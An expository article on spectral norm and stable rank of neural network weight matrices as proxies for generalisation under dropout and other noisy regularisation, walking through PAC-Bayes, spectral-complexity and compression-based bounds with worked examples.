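# Spectral norm and stable rank as proxies for generalisation in networks trained with noisy regularisation

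## Spectral norm, stable rank and noise in training

A neural network learns from a finite set of examples, but its users care mostly about how it performs on other examples. A model that is too limited misses structure in the data, while one that is too complex also fits the noise, which Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, calls over-fitting. The usual measure of over-fitting is the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's error on new data (its test error) and its error on the training data. A classifier that gets 1% of its training images wrong and 6% of new ones has a gap of five percentage points. A network that guesses at random has a gap of about zero, so a small gap does not imply a low test error, and a method can improve one without improving the other.

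Measuring the generalisation gap requires data held back from training. Researchers have therefore looked for proxies, which are quantities computed from a network's trained weights and used to rank networks by expected generalisation. The spectral norm and the stable rank are two such proxies. Both summarise how a weight matrix stretches vectors, and both appear in explanations of why noisy regularisation works. Noisy regularisation is any training method that randomly perturbs inputs, hidden units or weights to reduce overfitting, and dropout is the main example.

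For classifiers, the margin also matters. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest score. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. If the correct class scores 5 and the others score 3 and 1, the margin is 2. If the network picks the wrong class, the margin is negative. A wide margin is little evidence of confidence until it is compared with the size of the weights, because multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by ten multiplies every margin by ten without changing any decision.

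### Singular values and what they measure

A layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix $W$, usually adds a bias, and then applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry. Multiplying by $W$ turns the sphere of unit-length inputs into an ellipsoid, which may be flattened. The half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes are the singular values of $W$, written $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$. $W$ stretches a set of perpendicular input directions by these factors, the first by $\sigma_1$, the second by $\sigma_2$, and so on. The singular values of a diagonal matrix with positive diagonal entries are those entries. For example, diag(3,1,1) triples the first coordinate and leaves the other two unchanged.

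Three norms and two measures of spread follow from this list of numbers.

- The spectral norm $\|W\|_2 = \sigma_1$ is the most that $W$ can stretch any input vector.
- The Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$ also equals the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
- The nuclear norm $\|W\|_* = \sum_i \sigma_i$ is the plain sum. Penalising it pushes small singular values to zero.
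- The stable rank is $\|W\|_F^2 / \|W\|_2^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 / \sigma_1^2$, a number between 1 and the rank.
- The effective rank is $\exp(-\sum_i \tilde p_i \log \tilde p_i)$ with $\tilde p_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$, the exponential of the entropy of the normalised singular values.

| | diag(3,1,1) | diag(1,1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm | 3 | 1 |
| Frobenius norm | √11 ≈ 3.32 | √3 ≈ 1.73 |
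| Nuclear norm | 5 | 3 |
| Rank | 3 | 3 |
| Stable rank | 11/9 ≈ 1.22 | 3 |
| Effective rank | ≈ 2.59 | 3 |

The ordinary rank counts a matrix's nonzero singular values. It describes a trained network poorly because a singular value of one billionth counts as much as one of 1,000. *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs* (Sanyal, Torr and Dokania, 2019) describes the stable rank as a softer version of the rank that is less sensitive to small perturbations. In *The Effective Rank*, Roy and Vetterli similarly wanted a real-valued extension of the rank, because minimising an integer-valued quantity is generally impractical.

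Stable rank and effective rank summarise a matrix's singular values differently. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares, which gives 11/9, or about 1.22, for diag(3,1,1). It doesn't depend on how the rest of the sum is divided, so diag(3,√2,0) has the same stable rank, but its effective rank is lower, at about 1.87. The effective rank also gives small singular values more weight because it uses the singular values rather than their squares.

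Shehper and Vaswani (2026) observed this difference in *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio*. They trained language models of 3 billion parameters on data sets of different sizes, so that the models with little data saw it many times and overfitted. The stable rank of the unembedding matrix, which turns a model's internal state into a score for each possible next token, was about 15 to 20 whether or not the model overfitted. The effective rank of the same matrix differed between the overfitted models and the others, clearly under the Muon optimiser but only slightly under the more common Adam. The formula behind a reported effective rank also needs checking, since some authors use the entropy itself and divide it by the matrix's rank.

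The name "stable rank" can also mislead because deleting a row or column can raise a matrix's stable rank, though it never raises the rank, as *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (2024) points out. For example, removing the first row of diag(3,1,1) lowers the rank from 3 to 2 but raises the stable rank from 1.22 to 2, because it removes the dominant direction. Dropout deletes columns at random during training, so it can have the same effect.

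### The identity that ties the two proxies together

Rearranging the definition of the stable rank gives

$$\text{stable rank} \times \|W\|_2^2 = \|W\|_F^2.$$

A matrix's stable rank times its squared spectral norm equals its squared Frobenius norm. For diag(3,1,1) this gives 11/9 × 9 = 11, and for diag(1,1,1) it gives 3 × 1 = 3. The spectral norm and the stable rank are therefore not independent pieces of evidence about a network, and any claim about the effect of one has to specify what happens to the Frobenius norm.

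When training reduces the spectral norm, the stable rank can rise, fall or stay the same. If the Frobenius norm is fixed, a smaller spectral norm always means a higher stable rank. For example, spreading the energy of diag(3,1,1) evenly gives three singular values of about 1.91, which lowers the spectral norm from 3 to 1.91 and raises the stable rank from 1.22 to 3. If the spectral norm is fixed instead, a lower stable rank means a smaller Frobenius norm. Shrinking the two small values to give diag(3,½,½), for instance, lowers the stable rank to about 1.06. Both proxies fall together only if the squared Frobenius norm shrinks by a larger factor than the squared spectral norm. This happens in the move from diag(3,1,1) to diag(2,½,½), where the squared Frobenius norm falls from 11 to 4.5, the squared spectral norm falls from 9 to 4, and the stable rank drops to 1.125.

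### What rescaling changes

Multiplying a matrix by a nonzero constant does not change its stable rank, because every singular value is multiplied by the constant's absolute value and the factor cancels. For example, tripling diag(1,1,1) leaves its stable rank at 3. Spectral normalisation, a common technique that divides a weight matrix by its largest singular value, therefore does not change the stable rank, as Sanyal and colleagues note. The spectral norm grows or shrinks in proportion to the matrix's scale, and in many networks the scale of a single layer is arbitrary.

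The reason lies in the ReLU, the most familiar nonlinear function in these networks, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For any $c > 0$ it satisfies $\text{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\text{ReLU}(z)$. So in a network with two layers,

$$\frac{1}{c} W_2\,\text{ReLU}(c W_1 x) = W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1 x).$$

With $c = 10$, the first layer's spectral norm grows tenfold and the second's shrinks tenfold, but the network computes the same function and so has the same test error. (If the first layer has a bias, the bias must also be multiplied by $c$.) The spectral norm of a single layer in a ReLU network is therefore not determined by the function the network computes. This rescaling leaves the product of the spectral norms over all layers unchanged, but Sanyal and colleagues point out that scaling up the whole network can massively increase the product without changing any classification.

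Unlike the spectral norm, the stable rank doesn't change when a whole layer is rescaled, but it can change when a single hidden unit is rescaled. If $W_1$ and $W_2$ both equal diag(1,1,1), multiplying the first hidden unit's incoming weight by three and dividing its outgoing weight by three leaves the function unchanged. However, $W_1$ becomes diag(3,1,1), which has a stable rank of 1.22 instead of 3, and $W_2$ becomes diag(⅓,1,1), which has a stable rank of about 2.11. Neither proxy is therefore a property of the function alone. If either predicts generalisation, it must be because training tends to reach some of these equivalent sets of weights and not others.

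### Four ways of adding noise

Dropout in its original form switches off hidden units at random. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, write the outputs of a layer as a vector $y$, draw a mask $r$ whose entries are independently 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and feed the next layer the masked vector:

$$r_j \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p), \qquad z = W(r \odot y) + b,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Here $p$ is the probability of *keeping* a unit (many later authors quote the probability of dropping one). Each training example gets a fresh mask. At test time every unit is present, and the weights shrink to $pW$ so that the expected input to the next layer stays the same. Modern practice usually scales the surviving units by $1/p$ during training and leaves the weights alone afterwards. The two conventions are equivalent with suitable learning rates and initial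 weights, but they matter to anyone measuring a spectral norm: under the original convention with $p = 0.5$, the matrix in training has twice the spectral norm of the matrix in use. Its stable rank is the same in both.

The zeros and ones are not essential. Multiplicative Gaussian dropout replaces each hidden activation $h_i$ with

$$h_i\,\xi_i, \qquad \xi_i \sim \mathcal N(1, \sigma^2), \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

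This choice of $\sigma^2$ gives the noise the same mean and variance as Bernoulli dropout with $1/p$ scaling. The variance is 1 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.25 at $p = 0.8$. Srivastava and colleagues found that Gaussian noise worked about as well as Bernoulli dropout or slightly better, with 0.95% error against 1.08% on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 12.5% against 12.6% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Dropout's effect therefore probably does not depend on setting units exactly to zero.

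DropConnect, from Wan, Zeiler and colleagues (2013), in *Regularization of Neural Networks using DropConnect*, removes individual weights instead of whole units. With input $v$ and nonlinear function $a$, the layer computes

$$a\big((M \odot W)v\big), \qquad M_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p).$$

Dropping an input unit sets a full column of $W$ to zero, whereas DropConnect zeroes individual entries at random. For a given input and the same $p$, the two methods give each entry of $Wv$ the same mean and variance, but dropout disturbs all the entries together while DropConnect disturbs them independently. This difference disappears on averaging in some settings, such as linear networks with one hidden layer, for which Pal, Lane and colleagues (2019) proved the methods equivalent in *On the Regularization Properties of Structured Dropout*.

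The oldest of the four leaves the hidden units and weights alone and adds noise to the input:

$$x \mapsto x + \xi, \qquad \mathbb E[\xi_i] = 0, \qquad \mathbb E[\xi_i \xi_j] = \eta^2 \delta_{ij},$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise, so that each coordinate receives uncorrelated noise of variance $\eta^2$. This case shows most plainly how noise can act as a penalty. Averaging the training loss over the noise gives the ordinary loss plus an extra term, the induced regulariser. Bishop showed that for squared error and small noise, training this way is equivalent to adding

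$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathbb E_x \|J(x)\|_F^2$$

to the loss, where the Jacobian $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. The penalty favours functions that change little when the input moves a little.

For a single linear layer, the Jacobian is $W$ and the penalty is $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\|W\|_F^2$. By the identity above, this penalises the product of the stable rank and the squared spectral norm, but it does not determine which of the two will fall. A gradient step on the penalty alone shrinks all singular values by the same proportion, so the stable rank is unchanged. Any change in the stable rank comes from how the penalty interacts with the data.

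### The chain of claims

Noise during training can improve generalisation. Srivastava and colleagues found that dropout helped on every data set they tried, across images, speech, text and genetics, though in a separate test on MNIST it gave no improvement when the network had only 100 or 500 training examples. It is still an open question whether the spectrum of the weights, meaning the list of singular values, explains the improvement. This explanation requires that noise changes the spectrum and that the changed spectrum accompanies or causes better generalisation.

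Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Structured Dropout Variational Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks*, propose a form of Gaussian dropout in which the noise on different units is correlated and the network learns the correlation pattern. They argue that this method implicitly steers training towards solutions with smaller spectral norms and stable rank, and that these properties suggest better generalisation.

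Rescaling creates a difficulty for the first link. If a ReLU unit's incoming weights are scaled up by a factor of $c$ and its outgoing weights are scaled down by the same factor, the network behaves exactly as before under all four kinds of noise, and its average loss is unchanged. *Dropout* (2020), a theoretical paper on capacity control, credits earlier researchers with a similar result, that rescaling the weights of a deep network does not change the dropout penalty. The induced regulariser is therefore the same for a layer with a small spectral norm and a rescaled copy with a large one. If noise does shrink the norms of individual layers, the optimiser, the starting weights or an added penalty such as weight decay (proportional to the squared size of the weights) must also play a part.

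For the second link, correlation falls well short of showing causation. Noise might lower the test error and the spectral norm by separate routes. The two would then be correlated across networks, but lowering the norm by other means would not reduce the test error. Only experiments that change the spectrum directly can distinguish this from a causal effect.

Researchers also disagree about whether stable rank should be low or high. Sanyal and colleagues want it lower, and the best-known generalisation bounds are tighter when the spectral norm is small and, at a given spectral norm, when the stable rank is small. Others prefer a higher stable rank, because a layer then makes fuller use of its directions. There is also disagreement about how noise affects rank. *On the Analysis of Trajectories of Gradient Descent* (2018) argues that input noise and dropout help by *increasing* the rank of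 weight matrices. This is close to the opposite of what Nguyen and colleagues propose, although rank and stable rank do not always change together. It may be that neither direction is always better. In experiments that varied weight decay, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found that lower rank went, very roughly, with better generalisation and a smaller gap between training and validation, until the rank fell too low and performance collapsed.

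## The case that a small spectral norm and a small stable rank limit overfitting

The number of weights in a network poorly predicts how much it will overfit. In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) trained AlexNet twice on CIFAR-10, once with the correct labels and once with randomly shuffled labels. Both copies reached 100% accuracy on their training images. On other images, the first was right 77.22% of the time and the second 9.86%, about what guessing achieves with ten classes. The copies have the same number of weights, so a measure that distinguishes them has to depend on the values of the weights.

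The capacity argument uses two measures, the spectral norm and the stable rank of each weight matrix. If the spectral norms are small compared with the margins, a small change in the input or the weights cannot change a decision, and the boundary between classes cannot be very intricate. If the stable ranks are small, each weight matrix is close to one that takes far fewer numbers to describe. In both cases, training chooses from a smaller set of functions and has less scope to fit chance patterns in the data. A generalisation bound expresses this as an inequality. With high probability, the error on new data is at most the training error plus a term that depends on the weights and the number of examples.

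### The PAC-Bayes margin bound

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, proved the bound that ties the two proxies together most directly. It covers fully connected ReLU networks without biases. For any $\gamma, \delta > 0$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $m$ training examples, every choice of weights $w$ satisfies

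$$L_0(f_w) \le \widehat L_\gamma(f_w) + O\left(\sqrt{\frac{C(w) + \ln(dm/\delta)}{\gamma^2 m}}\right),$$

where the complexity of the weights is

$$C(w) = h\ln(dh)\,(Bd)^2 \,\Big(\sum_{i=1}^d \operatorname{srank}(W_i)\Big)\Big(\prod_{i=1}^d \|W_i\|_2\Big)^2.$$

- $f_w$ is the network with weights $w$, and $L_0(f_w)$ is its error rate on new data.
- $\widehat L_\gamma(f_w)$ is the fraction of training examples with a margin of $\gamma$ or less.
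- $B$ is the greatest length an input vector may have.
- $d$ is the number of layers, $h$ the number of units per layer, $W_i$ the weight matrix of layer $i$, and $\operatorname{srank}(W_i)$ its stable rank.
- $O$ hides a constant factor.

The bound depends on the two proxies through $C(w)$, which contains a product of squared spectral norms and a sum of stable ranks. A larger $\gamma$ shrinks the second term of the bound but increases the first, because more training examples fall short of the required margin.

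The product of the spectral norms is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can magnify the distance between two inputs. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) still interprets the product this way. The bound can be much larger than the true constant, because the direction that one layer stretches most may not be the one that the next layer stretches most. For example, the matrices diag(3,1) and diag(1,3) each have a spectral norm of 3, so the product of their norms is 9, but applying both only triples the length of any vector.

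### How the proof works

PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") gives guarantees for randomised predictors. Before seeing the data, one fixes a probability distribution $P$ over weights, called the prior. After training, one adds random noise $u$ to the learned weights $w$. The average test error of the noisy networks is at most their average training error plus a term that grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $KL(w+u\,\|\,P)$, which measures how far the distribution of noisy weights lies from the prior. The noise is added only for the analysis, so the theorem applies even to networks trained without noise.

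Neyshabur and colleagues first pass from the noisy networks to the actual one. Suppose that, with probability at least ½, the noise changes every class score by less than $\gamma/4$ on every allowed input. Margins then move by less than $\gamma/2$, so the noise cannot rescue an example that the network gets wrong by giving it a margin above $\gamma/2$, and it cannot push a training example with a margin above $\gamma$ below $\gamma/2$. This gives

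$$L_0(f_w) \le \widehat L_\gamma(f_w) + 4\sqrt{\frac{KL(w+u\,\|\,P) + \ln\frac{6m}{\delta}}{m-1}}.$$

More noise makes the divergence smaller, so the aim is to add as much as the margin allows.

How much is that? Let $U_i$ be the noise in layer $i$, with $\|U_i\|_2 \le \|W_i\|_2/d$. The output then changes by at most

$$|f_{w+u}(x) - f_w(x)|_2 \le e B \Big(\prod_{i=1}^d \|W_i\|_2\Big) \sum_{i=1}^d \frac{\|U_i\|_2}{\|W_i\|_2}.$$

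The argument bounds the error one layer at a time, starting from the input. The ReLU never enlarges a difference, so layer $i$ multiplies the error it receives by at most $\|W_i\|_2 + \|U_i\|_2$, which is at most $(1+1/d)\|W_i\|_2$. The layer also adds a new error, because $U_i$ acts on a signal whose length is at most $B$ times the product of the spectral norms of the layers below. Over $d$ layers, the factors $(1+1/d)$ multiply to less than $e$.

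The next step sets the noise scale. Rescaling whole layers of a ReLU network can give them all the same spectral norm $\beta$ without altering the function, the product of the norms or the stable ranks, so the proof can assume that they already have it. Let each entry of $u$ be an independent Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. With probability at least ½, every $U_i$ has a spectral norm of at most $s\sqrt{2h\ln(4dh)}$. Putting this into the perturbation bound and requiring a change of no more than $\gamma/4$ leads to

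$$s = \frac{\gamma}{42\, d B \beta^{d-1} \sqrt{h \ln(4dh)}}.$$

The prior must not depend on the trained weights, but $s$ depends on $\beta$. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore prove the result for a grid of values of $\beta$ fixed in advance, which loosens the bound slightly through constants and logarithmic terms.

The KL term now follows directly. If the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero with the same standard deviation $s$, the divergence is the squared length of the weight vector divided by $2s^2$. That squared length is the sum of the layers' squared Frobenius norms, so

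$$KL \le \frac{\sum_i \|W_i\|_F^2}{2s^2} = O\left(\frac{B^2 d^2 h\ln(dh)}{\gamma^2}\; \beta^{2d-2} \sum_i \|W_i\|_F^2\right).$$

The sum of stable ranks appears only when one takes out a further factor of $\beta^2$:

$$\beta^{2d-2}\sum_i \|W_i\|_F^2 \;=\; \beta^{2d} \sum_i \frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{\beta^2} \;=\; \prod_i \|W_i\|_2^2 \,\sum_i \frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|_2^2}.$$

The proof uses the Frobenius norm of each layer, which measures the distance from the prior, and the spectral norms of the other $d-1$ layers, which magnify an error made in that layer. It does not use the stable rank directly.

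### What the bound rewards

A lower stable rank tightens the bound only if the spectral norm stays fixed. If the Frobenius norm stays fixed instead, lowering the spectral norm raises the stable rank but still tightens the bound in any network with more than one layer. A network with three identical layers illustrates this.

| Each layer | Product of squared spectral norms | Sum of stable ranks | The two multiplied |
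|---|---|---|---|
| diag(3,1,1) | 729 | 3.67 | 2,673 |
| diag(3,½,½) | 729 | 3.17 | 2,309 |
| diag(1.91,1.91,1.91) | 49.3 | 9 | 444 |

Shrinking the two small singular values reduces the last column by about 14%. Spreading the same energy evenly across the singular values divides that column by six, even though it raises each layer's stable rank. In a deep network, the spectral norm affects the guarantee far more than the stable rank does, because it enters as a product over layers while the stable rank enters as a sum. A rise in a trained network's stable rank therefore doesn't imply that the theorem's guarantee has got worse.

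Rescaling a single hidden unit changes the bound, although rescaling whole layers against each other does not. In the earlier example of two diag(1,1,1) layers, rescaling one unit by a factor of three raises the product of squared norms times the sum of stable ranks from 6 to 30. The theorem still applies because it holds for every set of weights at once, so anyone using it may first rescale the units to make the bound as small as possible. This dependence on scaling is more of a problem for someone who takes the norms directly from a trained network.

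Neyshabur and colleagues also examined when their bound could be smaller than one based on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a classical measure that for these networks is roughly $d^2h^2$, the depth times the number of weights. In the most favourable case, where $B^2\prod_i\|W_i\|_2^2/\gamma^2$ is about 1 and all layers have similar norms, the norm-based bound is smaller if the stable rank is well below $h/d$. For ten layers of 1,000 units, that means well below 100. A large square matrix of independent Gaussian entries has a stable rank of about $h/4$, or 250 here, so random weights do not meet this condition. Training has to give the weights some structure, such as reduced rank or many units that resemble each other.

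### Spectral complexity and the margins of real networks

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, reached a similar result by another method. They counted how many networks it takes to approximate, to a given accuracy, every network whose norms stay within given limits. For ReLU networks their *spectral complexity* is

$$R = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^d \|W_i\|_2\Big)\left(\sum_{i=1}^d \frac{\|W_i^\top - M_i^\top\|_{2,1}^{2/3}}{\|W_i\|_2^{2/3}}\right)^{3/2}.$$

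The $M_i$ are reference matrices that one chooses before seeing the data, often zero, or the identity for networks whose layers start close to it. The norm $\|W_i^\top\|_{2,1}$ adds up the lengths of the units' incoming weight vectors. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every margin $\gamma > 0$,

$$L_0(f_w) \le \widehat L_\gamma(f_w) + \tilde O\left(\frac{\|X\|_F\, R}{\gamma m}\ln h + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}\right),$$

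where $\|X\|_F$ is the square root of the summed squared lengths of the training inputs, $h$ is now the largest dimension of any layer or of the input, and $\tilde O$ hides logarithms as well as constants. Since $\|X\|_F$ is at most $B\sqrt m$, the middle term also falls as $1/\sqrt m$.

Both bounds contain the product of the spectral norms divided by the margin, but they multiply it by different corrections. The PAC-Bayes bound of Neyshabur and colleagues has explicit factors for depth and width, whereas in the bound of Bartlett and colleagues these appear only inside logarithms and in the number of terms in the sum and product. The norm $\|W^\top\|_{2,1}$ lies between $\|W\|_F$ and $\sqrt h\,\|W\|_F$, and Bartlett and colleagues used this to show that the PAC-Bayes bound never improves on theirs, logarithms aside. Neyshabur and colleagues agree, but prefer their own approach because the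 proof is simpler.

The correction in the newer bound only loosely resembles a stable rank. Take a matrix with a single nonzero row and another whose rows are all identical. Both have rank 1 and stable rank 1, but at equal Frobenius norm the squared $(2,1)$ norm is $h$ times larger for the second. Bartlett and colleagues also proved a lower bound that makes the two proxies look even less equal. They showed that for the class of all ReLU networks whose spectral norms multiply to at most $r$, the ability to fit random signs, a standard measure of capacity, grows at least in proportion to $r$. An analysis that uses only this product to describe a network must therefore depend on it. Their lower bound contains no counterpart of the stable rank or of the $(2,1)$ norm, so it leaves open whether that part of either theorem is needed.

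Their experiments used AlexNet with plain gradient descent and no regularisation. On CIFAR-10, with both true and random labels, the product of the spectral norms closely tracked the rising generalisation gap during training, while the Frobenius norm of the weights did not. The product kept growing after the gap levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed this growth.

At the end of training, the raw margins had similar distributions for true and random labels. After Bartlett and colleagues divided each margin by the spectral complexity and the size of the data, the network trained on random labels had the smaller normalised margins. Normalised margins were much larger on MNIST, an easy data set, than on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of images in 100 classes and on which this network had a large test error, they were about as small as on CIFAR-10 with random labels.

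These results support the spectral norm more than the stable rank. The plots used the sum of absolute weights in the correction factor instead of the theorem's $(2,1)$ norm, and Bartlett and colleagues report a negligible difference when they tried the $(2,1)$ or Frobenius norm. Because the choice made so little difference, the results can't be evidence for a particular correction.

Bartlett and colleagues also varied the strength of weight decay on CIFAR-10, and the normalised margins did not visibly improve. Weight decay might have been expected to help, since it penalises the stable rank times the squared spectral norm, but its main effect was probably to shrink weights and margins together, which leaves their ratio unchanged. They connect the result to an earlier finding that explicit regularisation brings only minor gains in test error, and they leave open how to design a regulariser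 that does improve these margins.

### Stable rank as a count of parameters

Arora and colleagues derive the bound of Neyshabur and colleagues again in about a page, and in their version it is much easier to see why a small stable rank should help. Suppose that a simpler network $g$, described by $q$ numbers that can each take at most $r$ values, gives scores within $\gamma$ of those of the trained network $f$ on every training example. Then, with high probability,

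$$L_0(g) \le \widehat L_\gamma(f) + O\left(\sqrt{\frac{q \log r}{m}}\right).$$

We build $g$ by setting to zero every singular value of each weight matrix $W$ that is smaller than $\epsilon\|W\|_2$. Each remaining value contributes at least $\epsilon^2\|W\|_2^2$ to the squared Frobenius norm, so the number remaining is at most the stable rank divided by $\epsilon^2$. An $h \times h$ matrix of rank $k$ can be written with $2hk$ numbers instead of $h^2$. For example, if $h = 1{,}000$, the stable rank is 10 and $\epsilon = 1/2$, at most 40 singular values remain, so at most 80,000 numbers replace the original million.

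The spectral norms determine how small $\epsilon$ has to be. Deleting singular values in layer $i$ makes an error of at most $\epsilon\|W_i\|_2$ times the length of the layer's input, and the later layers can stretch this error by their own spectral norms. To keep each layer's effect on the output within $\gamma/3d$, Arora and colleagues set $\epsilon = \gamma/(3dB\prod_i\|W_i\|_2)$. The total count is then

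$$q \le \sum_i \frac{2h}{\epsilon^2}\,\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|_2^2} = \frac{18\, h d^2 B^2 \prod_i \|W_i\|_2^2}{\gamma^2} \sum_i \frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|_2^2},$$

which is the expression from the PAC-Bayes bound, up to constants and logarithms. The stable rank limits how many directions need keeping, and the spectral norms and the margin fix the accuracy required.

The method easily fails when the required $\epsilon$ is small. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the matrix in the example could need 10/0.0001 = 100,000 directions by this count. It has only 1,000, so using this count is much worse than storing the original matrix.

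### Noise sensitivity

The compression proof assumes that every later layer stretches an error as much as it possibly could. Arora and colleagues suspected that trained networks treat errors much better than that, and they defined a quantity to measure it. The noise sensitivity of a map $M$ at an input $x$ compares what happens to Gaussian noise with what happens to the signal:

$$\psi(M,x) = \mathbb E_{\eta}\left[\frac{\|M(x + \|x\|\eta) - M(x)\|^2}{\|M(x)\|^2}\right], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal N(0, I).$$

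If $M$ is a matrix, two lines connect this to the stable rank:

$$\mathbb E\,\big\|M\eta\|x\|\big\|^2 = \|x\|^2\, \mathrm{tr}\big(M\,\mathbb E[\eta\eta^\top]M^\top\big) = \|x\|^2\|M\|_F^2,$$

$$\psi(M,x) = \frac{\|M\|_F^2\,\|x\|^2}{\|Mx\|^2} \;\ge\; \frac{\|M\|_F^2}{\|M\|_2^2}.$$

The last step uses $\|Mx\| \le \|M\|_2\|x\|$. The noise spreads over all directions, while the signal can lie along the few that the matrix stretches most. A matrix with a high stable rank doesn't stretch a few directions much more than the rest, so it cannot amplify the signal much more than the noise.

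Stable rank is only a lower bound on sensitivity, so a low stable rank makes low sensitivity possible but does not ensure it. For diag(3,1,1), the sensitivity is 11/9, equal to the stable rank, if $x$ lies along the first coordinate, but it is 11 if $x$ lies along the second. For diag(1,1,1), it is 3 for every $x$. The matrix with the lower stable rank can therefore be either more robust or much less robust than the other, depending on where the data lie. The squared stretch of a matrix with $n$ columns, averaged over all directions, is $\|M\|_F^2/n$. An input stretched by that amount has a sensitivity of $n$ under any matrix. The benefit comes from alignment between the data and the leading singular directions. This seems to me the weakest point in the case for stable rank as a proxy, since a spectrum contains no information about alignment.

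Arora and colleagues therefore measure the alignment directly. The *layer cushion* $\mu_i$ is the largest number for which $\mu_i\|W_i\|_F\|z\| \le \|W_i z\|$ holds for every input $z$ that layer $i$ receives on the training data. Its inverse square is the layer's noise sensitivity on the worst training example. Shin (2021), in *Compressing Heavy-Tailed Weight Matrices for Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, notes that $1/\mu_i$ is at least the square root of the layer's stable rank. Arora and colleagues use cushions for single layers and for stretches of several layers to prove a bound in which the norm of the network's output replaces the product of the spectral norms.

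They tested these quantities on CIFAR-10. In a VGG-19 network with 92.45% validation accuracy, they added Gaussian noise to one layer's input, scaled to a tenth of that input's norm, and the noise's relative effect shrank rapidly in the layers above. Training made the layer cushions much larger than they were with random weights, especially from the eighth layer up, where most of the parameters are. An AlexNet trained on true labels had larger cushions than one trained on shuffled labels. These comparisons fit the theory, but they concern the cushion, which depends on the data as well as the weights, and the stable rank only sets an upper limit on it.

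### Weights of nearly low rank

Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, prove bounds that cover the range between ordinary rank and stable rank. They use the Schatten quasi-norm, defined by $\|W\|_{\mathrm{sc},p}^p = \sum_i \sigma_i^p$, where $p$ is an exponent between 0 and 2 and has nothing to do with dropout's probability of keeping a unit. Dividing by the spectral norm gives a family of soft ranks,

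$$r_p(W) = \frac{\|W\|_{\mathrm{sc},p}^p}{\|W\|_2^p} = \sum_i \left(\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_1}\right)^p.$$

At $p = 2$ this is the stable rank, and it approaches the rank as $p$ approaches 0. For diag(3,1,1), it is 3 at $p = 0$, 1.67 at $p = 1$ and 1.22 at $p = 2$.

For a ReLU network with reference matrices of zero, the main quantity in their theorem is

$$\mathcal R^2 = \sum_{\ell=1}^d \Big[B\prod_{i=1}^d\|W_i\|_2\Big]^{\frac{2p_\ell}{p_\ell+2}} \, r_{p_\ell}(W_\ell)^{\frac{2}{p_\ell+2}}\, \big[h_\ell + h_{\ell-1}\big]^{1+\frac{p_\ell}{p_\ell+2}},$$

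where $h_\ell$ is the width of layer $\ell$. The generalisation gap, measured with a loss that counts small margins as partial errors, grows with $\mathcal R\sqrt{d/m}$, apart from further terms and a factor that depends on depth and margin. Each layer has its own exponent $p_\ell$, and the theorem holds for all exponents at once, so one can choose the best after training.

At $p_\ell = 0$ the spectral norms appear only inside logarithms, and each layer contributes its rank times the sum of its input and output widths, which is a parameter count for a low-rank matrix. With uniform width $h$ and rank $r$, the number of examples needed grows as $hrd^2$, compared with $h^2d^2$ from ordinary parameter counting. At $p_\ell = 2$ the layer contributes the square root of its stable rank, the product of the spectral norms, and the width to the power 3/2. Raising $p_\ell$ reduces the contribution of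 a long tail of small singular values but increases the dependence on the spectral norms.

The exchange comes from the proof, which splits the singular values of a matrix at a threshold. Few values lie above it, so counting parameters gives a small bound on their contribution. The values below it are many but small, so the proof uses norms to bound their contribution. Ledent and colleagues choose the threshold that balances the two bounds.

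This strengthens the case that low rank limits capacity, but makes it less dependent on small spectral norms, because low rank can limit capacity even where the spectral norms are large. Stable rank is one of several ways to measure low rank, and not obviously the best. Ledent and colleagues note that their theorem needs weight matrices of nearly low rank, while most research on the low-rank tendencies of deep networks concerns the activations, which is related but not equivalent. They also note that the weight matrices of smaller networks and layers do not always have nearly low rank, and that even at $p = 2$ the result does not reduce exactly to the earlier norm-based bounds, because some dependence on the widths remains.

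### Bounds too large to guarantee anything

An obvious objection to these bounds is that they are too large. Arora and colleagues computed the leading term of several bounds for their VGG-19 network, ignoring factors such as depth and logarithms. The smallest of the earlier bounds, from Bartlett and colleagues, came to about $10^{15}$, far above the VC dimension. This figure acts as an effective number of parameters, and the generalisation gap is bounded by the square root of its ratio to the number of training examples. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, that gives a limit of about 140,000. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, the bound is *vacuous*, meaning that it is true but rules nothing out.

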